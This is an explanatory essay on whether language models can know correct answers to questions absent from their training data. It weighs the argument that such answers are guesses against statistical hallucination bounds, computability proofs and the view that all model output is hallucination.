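# Whether neural networks that generalise from training patterns can know correct answers

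## The question, the argument and the terms

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large collections of writing to produce text. People use it, among many other things, to answer questions. Many of its answers are right, but others are fluent, specific and false, and the wording doesn't show which are which. Some observers conclude that the network has learned a great many facts and occasionally gets one wrong. Others think it has learned only patterns of phrasing, not facts, and that its right answers are a by-product.

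One argument for the sceptical view starts from the question rather than from the machine. It is the wording argument, and it runs like this:

1. The wording of a factual question does not determine its answer.
2. A neural network learns only regularities between the inputs and the outputs in its training samples.
3. So for a question that was not in the samples, the network has nothing to go on.
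4. So any right answer it gives is luck, and all its answers are hallucinations.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that illustrates the first premise. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The wording of the question doesn't indicate a day of the year, so whoever answers correctly must have got the date from somewhere else.

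*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) illustrates the second and third premises. A language model maps one text to another, and training fits that mapping to samples, much as one draws a curve through dots on a graph. The curve must also take some value between the dots. Many curves pass through the same dots, and nothing available during training shows which of them will be right where there is no dot.

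The step from 3 to 4 needs its own defence. The premises concern only questions that the samples left out, while the conclusion covers every answer, including answers to questions that appeared in the samples thousands of times. A defender has to add that the network does the same thing in both cases, so that a right answer to a familiar question deserves no more credit than a lucky guess at an unfamiliar one. A smaller gap is that a network with no basis for an answer could output "I don't know", which is neither a lucky answer nor, on most definitions, a hallucination.

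### How a network comes to give an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

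Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the same network can predict other people's text or generate its own, and that these tasks have different standards of success. When someone is typing that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, a phone keyboard does well to offer "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up sentences of this sort will write falsehoods nearly every time.

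The probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In the first stage of training a program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that really came next, and computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. It then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and does this again over an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. After that the weights stay fixed. When someone asks a question, the network has only its weights and the prompt, meaning the text it receives as input. (A system that searches the web first puts more into the prompt than the question, and the wording argument does not reach that case.)

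If the training text never gave a person's birthday and the network has no other information about them, its best policy is to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, for a penalty of ln 365, or about 5.9, each time. If it put all its probability on one date, the penalty would be infinite whenever that date was wrong. Training does not favour admitting ignorance either, since, as Kalai and Vempala observe, "never mind, I have no idea" is an unlikely continuation when the training text contains no such retractions. A base model therefore produces a date, which has one chance in 365 of being right. The model is literally guessing, and the training objective leads it to do so even when the data has no faults. Post-training can change this behaviour, but it cannot supply the missing date unless somebody includes it.

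### Patterns and one-off facts

A network generalises when it uses regularities found in its training data to give outputs for inputs that were not in that data. It memorises when it stores a particular association that no regularity would have predicted. The output alone may not show which happened. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that prints all 31 digits may have stored them from a training page or worked them out.

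They separate memorisation from generalisation by counting bits. They measure how much shorter a training example becomes when the trained model is used to compress it, then subtract what a reference model of the general pattern would have saved. The remainder is memorisation. To measure capacity, they trained networks on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern, so everything the network retains must be memorised. They found a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per weight. The networks were small, and random strings are unlike ordinary training data. Still, the result counts against premise 2 as it stands, because a network evidently does store things other than regularities. A defender can repair the premise by adding "and particular associations" after "regularities". This change doesn't undermine the rest of the argument, because storing one person's birthday doesn't help a network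 work out anyone else's.

However, a model can memorise only a limited amount of text. Morris and colleagues cite a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes. Its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, some two hundred times as much, so the model could not have stored all of it word for word.

Facts can be arbitrary or rule-governed, a distinction that parallels the one in the learner. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or Alexa Wilkins's lunch, are those one cannot work out from other facts or patterns. Rule-governed facts follow from a rule or from other facts. Kalai and Vempala call them systematic and give the example 572 < 120523. In a later paper, Kalai and colleagues make "arbitrary" exact by treating each correct answer as a random draw, independent of the answers to all other questions. Under this definition, knowing every other birthday in the world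 would not help someone work out a stranger's. Real facts often depart from this idealised case, and how far they depart matters a good deal.

### Four questions

Four example questions keep these cases apart.

| Question | Kind of fact | In the training text? | What the network could draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is Einstein's birthday? | Arbitrary | Many times | Repeated statements of the date |
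| When is the birthday of someone the text mentions once, say in an obituary? | Arbitrary | Once | A single exposure |
| When is the birthday of someone the text never mentions? | Arbitrary | Never | At most, hints in the name and phrasing |
| What is 14159 + 26535? | Rule-governed | Probably not | Other sums, and any procedure learned from them |

Only the never-mentioned birthday fits all the premises. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the samples, and Kalai and colleagues remark that large models rarely get such facts wrong. The once-mentioned birthday is in the samples too, but whether one passing mention leaves anything usable in the weights is an empirical question. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors that depends on exactly such cases.

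Xu uses the sum to illustrate why training sets cannot cover every input. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and no collection of text lists them all. This sum has now appeared in print, so a newer model may have been trained on it, but any other pair would illustrate the point as well. The wording of the question determines the answer, 40694, for anyone who can add, so premise 1 is false of the sum. A defender may reply that "factual question" was not meant to include arithmetic. That is a fair way to save the premise, but the argument then covers only arbitrary facts, and the defender has to explain which facts count as arbitrary.

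### What makes a question new

Premise 3 is about questions "not in the samples", which can mean at least three things. The question may be a familiar one in new words. It may combine stored facts that never appeared together. For example, perhaps nobody has ever written down whether Darwin's or Einstein's birthday comes first in the calendar year, but the answer (Darwin's) follows from the two dates. Or the fact itself may be missing from everything the network read. Premise 3 is most plausible on this last reading, and it is easy to assume that it is just as plausible on the other two.

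Researchers made a version of that slide when they tested early question-answering systems. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three standard sets of trivia and search-engine questions. No test question appeared verbatim in the matching training set, but when annotators checked a thousand test questions from each, between 28 and 34 per cent had a paraphrase there, usually differing by a word or two. In one such pair, both questions asked which actor played Pink in the film *The Wall*, but only one of them included the band's name in the title. A system could score well on these questions by storing the training question and recognising it again.

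Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, then sorted test questions into paraphrases of a training question, new combinations of parts that had each occurred in training, and questions that name a person, work or other entity absent from the training questions. These categories are useful, but both teams measured newness only against the question-and-answer pairs from the last stage of training, at most about 79,000 of them. Some of the networks had been trained on far more text before that. The largest, T5-11B, matched the expected answer on 12.6 per cent of the new-entity questions in one set, and some of those answers presumably came from its earlier training. That model is obsolete and its score matters little now, but a question can still be new to one stage of a network's training and old to another. Anyone who claims that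 a model answered or failed a "novel question" therefore needs to specify which training data the question was new to.

### Three meanings of "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" in the conclusion is as ambiguous as "new". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word increasingly came to mean factual error. An answer can be a hallucination in the older sense but not the newer one. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. The reply is a hallucination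 in the older sense because it contradicts the passage, even though it is correct.

Researchers still use "hallucination" in different senses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

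Three senses of "hallucination" matter for the wording argument. In the most common sense, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues use the word this way, and it has this meaning from here on unless otherwise stated. Kim and colleagues favour a stricter sense, which requires the error to be confident. They then divide confident errors by whether rewording the question can get the right answer from the same model. If some rewording does, the information was accessible, and if none does, it is probably missing or inaccessible.

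In another sense, a hallucination is any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues mention this common alternative and note that their result also covers it, because they assume error-free training data, and a false statement cannot be grounded in text that is all true. With real data, an output can be true but ungrounded, as when a model guesses the never-mentioned birthday correctly, or false but grounded, as when it repeats a popular misconception. The sum is harder to classify, since 40694 is grounded in the training data only if following a learned rule counts as grounding.

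The widest sense takes in every output. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and that people apply the label only when the result turns out to be wrong. Martin Fowler, in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, credits his former colleague Rebecca Parsons with the same idea, that hallucinations are what a language model produces and some of them happen to be useful. A 2024 post from the software consultancy Scott Logic supplies a reason: the model generates the most plausible next word whether the outcome is true or false, so the two cases have no difference in cause. (The post would drop the word altogether, because it suggests that false outputs are abnormal.)

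Whether line 4 is true depends on what "hallucination" means. If hallucinations are falsehoods, a single correct answer about Einstein refutes the claim that "all its answers are hallucinations". If they are ungrounded outputs, the claim depends on what the weights contain. If the word covers every output, the claim is true by definition, and the remaining question is whether the shared process is a good reason to use the word so broadly.

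### Where the disagreements lie

There are three responses to the wording argument. The first is that a network can only guess at facts that follow no pattern, unless they appeared often enough in its training text. The second is more sweeping and treats everything a language model outputs as hallucination, including correct answers. The third, which conflicts with both, is that networks store answers in their weights and retrieve them when asked.

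People disagree on four points. The first is how much of an answer the wording of a question reveals, since names and phrasing may contain hints even about facts that look arbitrary. The second is which kinds of new question a trained network can answer. The third is whether a model can distinguish the answers it recalls from the ones it makes up, which determines whether "I don't know" is a real option for it. The fourth is what knowing an answer requires beyond getting it right.

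## The case that a network can only guess at facts that follow no pattern

The wording argument is strongest when its defender applies it only to arbitrary facts that the training data never gave, rather than to all answers. The defender can say that no way of learning from the data does better than guessing on those facts. Kalai and Vempala turned this claim into a theorem, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". Their results quantify the errors, which the informal argument doesn't do. The results apply to any procedure that takes a finite set of examples and produces a probability distribution over text, not just to neural networks or next-word prediction, so a careful archivist with only the same documents would face the same limit.

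### A first bound, for text written without a prompt

Kalai and Vempala work with "factoids", plausible pieces of information such as who ate what, where and on which day. They assume that each training document states at most one factoid, that every stated factoid is true, and that false factoids far outnumber true ones. Their most important assumption is that every factoid missing from the data is equally likely to be true. This is premise 1 in mathematical form, because it means the content of an unseen factoid doesn't indicate whether it is true.

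Under these assumptions the following holds for any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber truths and the data set is large. A calibrated model will therefore make things up at about the monofact rate. If half of all posts about lunch state something that appears nowhere else, about half of the lunch posts the model writes will be false.

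However, this theorem covers models that generate text without a prompt, while the wording argument is about questions. Kalai and colleagues used a different argument to extend the result to questions.

### From judging answers to giving them

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that looks easier than answering, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A judge sees a question and a candidate answer, and has to say whether the answer is valid. Half of the candidates are valid answers of the kind found in the training data, and the other half are wrong answers picked at random.

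Any language model can serve as the judge. If a question has |E| possible wrong answers, the rule is to accept a candidate when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then links the judge's mistakes to the model's own:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In this formula err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, err_iiv is the share of candidates that the judge misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid answers, which is two if "I don't know" counts as valid alongside the correct one. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. (Where questions differ, |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.)

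For the never-mentioned birthday, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date. This includes the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is one half. Doubling it and subtracting 2/364 gives an error rate of at least 99.5 per cent. The actual error rate for a uniform guess is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

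The general proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model gave that answer a probability above the threshold, so it will produce that answer fairly often. If the judge rejects a correct answer, the model did not give it a probability above the threshold. A calibrated model gives the answers in this low-probability group the same total probability as the training distribution does. The correct answers in the group are few and each has a low probability, so they take up only a little of that total, and the rest goes to wrong answers. Giving valid answers is therefore at least as hard, in this sense, as recognising them, and whatever makes a classification problem unlearnable also makes a language model err.

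### The bound for arbitrary facts

Arbitrary facts are an extreme case of an unlearnable classification problem. The Arbitrary Facts model keeps the independent random draws described earlier and makes every possible answer to a question equally likely. Some questions come up far more often than others, as Einstein's birthday does. For each question there is also some probability that a training example answers it and some probability that the example says "I don't know". After N such examples, any learning algorithm satisfies this bound with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

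err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the share of the trained model's responses that are wrong, when the questions come up as often as they did in training.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N.
- min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.
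- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The term containing them allows for luck in which examples the training data happens to include.
- δ is the miscalibration, as before.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20 per cent and there are 100 million training examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4 and its square root is 10,000, so the third term is about 145.5/10,000, or 1.5 points. Subtracting both terms from the singleton rate gives an error rate of at least about 18 per cent, minus δ.

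The bound depends heavily on the size of the data set. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to nearly 12 percentage points and the guaranteed error rate drops below 8 per cent. With ten thousand examples, the bound is negative and so imposes no constraint.

In the second half of the theorem, which people quote less often, Kalai and colleagues construct an efficient, perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. In the example this comes to about 20.1 per cent, so the lower bound is close to the best that anyone could prove. The theorem guarantees errors on nearly a fifth of the responses but allows a learner to make none on the other four fifths, which counts against the conclusion that all of a model's answers are guesses.

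### What the singletons measure

To illustrate the result, Kalai and colleagues write in their introduction that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The model can still be right about every birthday it saw once. The calibrated learner in the second half of the theorem memorises every answer in the data, including those that appear only once, so it errs only on questions that the data didn't answer.

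Singletons can be used to estimate how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not yet seen, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of items in the sample whose kind has appeared only once. If one example is removed at random from the training data, its question will be missing from the rest only if the example was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that an example is new relative to the other N − 1, and a fresh example stands in almost the same relation to the whole data set. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the estimate that, with 100 million examples, is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point with 99 per cent confidence.

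Given the share of unseen questions, the errors follow from reasoning much like the wording argument. The answer to an unseen question did not influence the training data, so it did not influence the trained model either. We can therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training, which gives any date the model favours a one in 365 chance of being correct.

The phrase "20 per cent of birthday facts" also does not distinguish facts from mentions of facts. Suppose the data contains 100 birthday statements, 20 about people who appear once each and 80 about eight people who appear ten times each. The theorem uses the singleton rate, the share of statements about people who appear only once, which is 20 per cent here. But those 20 people are 71 per cent of the 28 people in the data.

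Real networks may do worse than the ideal learner and forget some facts that appeared once in their training data. Forgetting would add to the errors, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

### Why a model can escape by declining to answer

Everything so far includes the qualification "minus δ", so the argument for base models depends on δ being small. The model gives some answers a probability above the threshold, and δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that falls among those answers and the share of the training distribution that does.

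If 70 per cent of the model's output falls above the threshold but only 60 per cent of the training text does, scaling all the high probabilities down a little and the low ones up would reduce the average penalty on the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the penalty as one adjusts this scaling. Training moves the model towards settings where no small change reduces the penalty, so it tends to remove δ. The researchers also cite histograms that OpenAI published for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and afterwards they matched less well. This supports the assumption only indirectly because, as Kalai and Vempala note, calibration on a four-option exam differs from calibration over everything a model might write.

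After post-training there is no reason to expect δ to stay small, and Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the bound because the program is badly calibrated. In the Arbitrary Facts model, new examples drawn from the training distribution sometimes answer questions that the training data left out, while the program never does. Its δ therefore equals the share of new examples that answer such a question. That share is about the singleton rate, sr, so sr − δ is roughly zero.

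Poor calibration doesn't help by itself. A model that answers "3 July" with complete confidence for every stranger also has a large δ, and it is still wrong 364 times out of 365. What helps is abstention, and it helps only with part of the problem. A model that abstains no longer states a false date, but it doesn't know the true one either. So the wording argument's claim that a network cannot know such a fact survives, and its claim that the network must hallucinate does not. (Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of guessing after post-training largely to grading that rewards it.)

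Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the quantities in the first theorem change together. They trained very simple models on 10,000 statements, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models predicted each item only from the one before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theorem allows this share to be lower than the monofact rate because miscalibration rose as well.

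They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested, which included language models fine-tuned on short biographies. The results fit the theory well, but a model that generates statements unprompted can reduce its errors by keeping to facts it has seen often. When someone asks about a particular stranger, the topic is fixed, so greater confidence about other people's details does not help.

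### Errors without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether the result needs calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that don't appear in its training data. They drop calibration but keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that truths are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. On average, at least a fraction 1 − K/|U| of the innovation rate falls on falsehoods. If there are 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, a model that gives 10 per cent of its probability to unseen statements will give at least 9.99 per cent to false ones, on average. This holds whether the model spreads that probability over many unseen statements or puts it all on one, because each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance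 of being true.

This result strengthens the case in two ways. It rules out confident guessing as an exception, since the only models in this framework that never hallucinate are those that never go beyond their data. It also implies that more data would not solve the problem, because a model that still innovates will hallucinate at a comparable rate however large the data set is. Das and Srivastava reach this conclusion without the extra assumption that Kalai and Vempala needed to stop their bound from weakening as the data grows.

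The argument's weak point is its assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This fails for a model that can add, because it gives "14159 + 26535 = 40694" and "14159 + 26535 = 40695" the same chance if neither is in the data. The assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't settle how far it holds elsewhere. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. But this judgement tests coherence more than truth, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship persists in modern language models. They add that feedback on outputs might let a model keep innovating while hallucinating less.

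Other theoretical work shows that an algorithm can be right about unseen cases when they do share a structure. In a framework that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, a "language" is a set of strings. An algorithm receives members of an unknown language one at a time and must produce members that it hasn't yet received. Suppose the language is the set of all multiples of some unknown number. After receiving 12, the algorithm can output 24, 36 and 48 and be right every time, without determining whether the number is 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors.

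Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, extended the framework to algorithms that keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they found an uncountable collection of languages that an algorithm can generate with errors at that rate but no lower. For one collection, every algorithm has some target language for which it never produces a correct string. These results don't change the bound for birthdays, because the algorithm chooses which string to produce rather than answering a question. They do contradict any general claim that new outputs must be guesses. The number of unavoidable errors depends on how the possible truths are related, and in the Arbitrary Facts model they are unrelated.

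### Hallucination as failed generalisation

Bowen Xu makes a broader claim than Kalai and colleagues, since he doesn't restrict it to arbitrary facts. He separates errors by their source. Some arise because the world has changed, as when someone has learned that China's capital is Chang'an, which it once was. He calls these outdated knowledge and doesn't count them as hallucinations. In false memorisation, a model contradicts its own training data. Developers can in principle correct these errors, because the data is finite and they can adjust the model until it fits. Xu argues that false generalisation, in which a model plausibly extends its past experience to a new case but gets it wrong, is inevitable.

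He supports this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. The same idea applies to prediction, where we can check it by counting. Four yes-or-no questions that the training data didn't cover have sixteen possible answer keys. If all sixteen are equally likely, answering "yes" every time will get two right on average, and so will any other method. A learner can beat chance only if some keys are more likely than others and its method happens to suit those keys.

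Xu also relies on what he calls the open-world assumption. An intelligent system has to deal with unlimited time, space and tasks, so nothing guarantees that the future will resemble its training data. He repeats Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. Xu accepts that more data can make errors rare in a closed world, where new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

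These premises establish that a network can be wrong about a new case, but not that it often is. A network that added five-digit numbers correctly 999,999 times in a million would still be fallible in Xu's sense, because its past success wouldn't guarantee the next sum. Showing that networks are unreliable would require an error rate, which the open-world assumption doesn't provide. The No Free Lunch theorem does provide one, but only by treating every possible world as equally likely, and on that assumption physicists and doctors are also no better than chance. Xu doesn't make that assumption. He says that no agent could adapt to a wholly unstable environment, and he stresses that people make the same kinds of error. He concludes that we should tolerate hallucination as a by-product of generalising and try to make the errors intelligible. Anyone who uses his argument to show that networks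 can't know the answers to new questions has to accept the same conclusion about people.

Xu's argument also doesn't fit the birthday example. He describes false generalisation as failing to give an answer that was absent from the training data but that a person could have inferred, and nobody could infer a stranger's birthday. He mentions lack of information separately, as another reason why people hold false beliefs. The errors Xu considers inevitable therefore occur on different questions from those in the bound by Kalai and colleagues, so support for one argument does not count as support for the other.

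Xu rejects abstention as a general remedy. A system that has learned "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x" should be able to work out 1 × 2, and if it replies "I don't know" to everything outside its records, it is only a database. Training a second model to catch the first one's errors doesn't solve the problem either, since the second model also has to generalise. Both points are fair, but they show that a system would have to be much less useful to avoid every error. Abstaining on arbitrary facts outside its records would make it only slightly less useful, because it could not have worked them out anyway.

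### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

The best-known claim that hallucination is inevitable comes from computability theory. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Z. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function from strings to strings and compares it with a "ground truth" function f, which gives exactly one correct output for each input. The model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on any input.

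The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It considers a table with a row for every model in some computable list, at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question. Each cell contains that model's answer to that question. The proof then defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that its first answer differs from the first model's, its second answer differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong about at least one question. A small change gives a stronger result. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, each model is wrong about every question from its own place in the list onwards, and so about infinitely many.

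The proof is valid, but it has little to do with whether a network can know a birthday. It shows that a given model fails in some world, and f describes a world built to contradict the models. The proof applies just as well to a calculator. Since f is computable, its answers also aren't arbitrary in the sense that matters for the wording argument. Bowen Xu objects that the definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives another answer. He also points out that real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many, and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. In practice it couldn't, because even with 26 letters and a space there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters.

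Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give a more useful reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They allow each question to have several acceptable answers and prove a slightly stronger version of the negative result, but argue that it doesn't matter in practice because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. For example, if someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, the number 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, there are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the chance of picking one of them is less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, given enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. They conclude that if a real model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm.

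This rules out diagonalisation as an explanation of everyday errors, but it is less reassuring about arbitrary facts. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the answers to different questions are related. Without such an assumption, a learner can't work out an unseen answer from the ones it has seen, so errors can shrink only as the data includes more of the questions people are likely to ask. Someone who defends the wording argument can accept this, because a question whose answer is in the data isn't new.

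Suzuki and colleagues also set Kalai and Vempala's result aside, wrongly describing it as a case in which the training data and the real world have different distributions. Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the same distribution they test against, and the errors arise because a finite sample leaves things out. The two results differ over how much the sample leaves out as it grows. If the singleton rate falls towards zero, so does the bound, and Suzuki and colleagues' optimism is justified. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the rate often doesn't fall. In many collections that follow a power law, a steady fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection gets, and the web contains many meeting notes and posts that record unremarkable facts found nowhere else.

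### Which facts the bounds cover

Kalai and Vempala say their result gives no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in the data, or about systematic facts such as sums. Their examples of repeated facts include references to scientific papers, which language models became notorious for inventing. Authors advertise their papers, and even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the data, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

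Models also make errors about facts that follow a rule, but for other reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues classify DeepSeek-V3's error as the failure of a poor model. A better model can fix this kind of error, but it can't work out a person's birthday that is missing from its training data.

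Facts that look arbitrary can still follow a pattern. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A learner can pick up that pattern, which lowers the hallucination rate that the theorem guarantees. The theorem also can't be used to work out how often a particular chatbot errs, because it assumes that people ask questions as often as those questions come up in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. The 18 per cent in the example also depends on an assumed singleton rate.

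Because the Arbitrary Facts model draws every answer independently, the bound doesn't apply to answers that follow from other facts, such as whether Darwin's or Einstein's birthday comes first in the year.

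## The case that everything a language model says is hallucination

The statistical results allow for correct answers, but a broader view questions whether even those count as knowledge. On this view, a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, and people apply the label "hallucination" after checking the result. The model would then know Einstein's birthday no better than a stranger's, even when it gives Einstein's correctly.

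### Karpathy's dream machines

Karpathy made his statement in a post on X on 9 December 2023 (Neowin, *Bug or a feature?*). He called language models "dream machines" and wrote that a prompt starts the dream, the model continues it from a "hazy recollection of its training documents", and the result is useful most of the time (quoted in Willison, 2023). He says a language model is "100% dreaming" and has the hallucination problem, while a search engine is "0% dreaming" and has a creativity problem, because it can only return what already exists (quoted in The Decoder, *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*).

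People who quote the post often leave out its ending, where Karpathy separates the language model from an assistant built on it. He writes that the model has no hallucination problem but the assistant does, and that developers should fix it. He suggests that an assistant can look up documents, use other tools, check its own work, or compare several answers to the same question. Developers can also try to read the model's uncertainty from its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt.

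Two of these remedies don't fit the view that everything a model says is hallucination. Comparing answers helps only if invented answers vary more than recalled ones, and reading uncertainty from activations works only if the activations differ between the two cases. The phrase "hazy recollection" also implies that something from the training documents remains in the model. Karpathy's point is about how a model generates text, so it implies only that the model generated a correct answer in the usual way.

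Fowler draws similar advice from the version he attributes to Rebecca Parsons, in which a correct answer is a hallucination that somebody finds useful. He recommends asking a model the same question more than once, perhaps in different words, and at least three times if the answer is a number. This can expose guessing, because a model that picks a birthday at random from 365 dates will give the same one three times in a row only about once in 133,000 tries. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is a good reason to distrust all three. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model that favours 3 July for every stranger will give the same wrong date each time.

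### Whether one process means no knowledge

The Scott Logic post argues more fully for treating true and false outputs alike. When a picture falls off a wall, we look for a cause, such as a bent nail, because a hook normally holds a picture up. When someone rolls six sixes in a row, the result is unlikely but nothing has gone wrong. According to the post, a model's false outputs are like the sixes, because no mechanism in the model keeps falsehoods out, and an error often disappears if someone trivially changes the prompt or runs the model again. The post concludes that the true and false cases are "causally indistinguishable".

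A model's answer about Einstein's birthday depends on what people have written, unlike the roll of a die. If developers changed 14 March to 15 March in every training passage about his birth and retrained the model, it would presumably answer 15 March. When the model gives a birthday for a stranger whom the training text never mentions, there is no such passage to change. So the two answers have different causes, even though the same procedure produces both.

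Measuring instruments show why this matters. A thermometer works in the same way in the shade, where it is right about the air, and in direct sun, where it reads too high. We can still learn the temperature from it. A stopped clock also works in the same way all day, and it is right twice, but nobody can learn the time from it. The thermometer's reading would have been different on a colder day, whereas the clock's would have been the same at any hour. A language model may be like the thermometer on Einstein's birthday and like the clock on a stranger's. (It is a thermometer that somebody read once and wrote down, since the answers don't follow later changes in the world.)

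Human memory is a closer parallel. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". People often recalled "sleep", which was not on the list, at about the same rate as words from the middle of it. Many psychologists conclude that remembering is a kind of reconstruction that produces both true and false recollections, though they disagree about whether both kinds draw on the same stored traces. People still say that someone who correctly recalls "bed" remembers it.

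The Scott Logic post rejects a comparison between models and people, arguing that people have a picture of the world that they keep correcting as evidence arrives, and that a model has none. This is largely true after training, because the weights no longer change. During training, though, the text does correct the weights, and a birthday that appears in a thousand documents is second-hand evidence. The answer about Einstein doesn't depend on whether the result deserves the name "model of the world".

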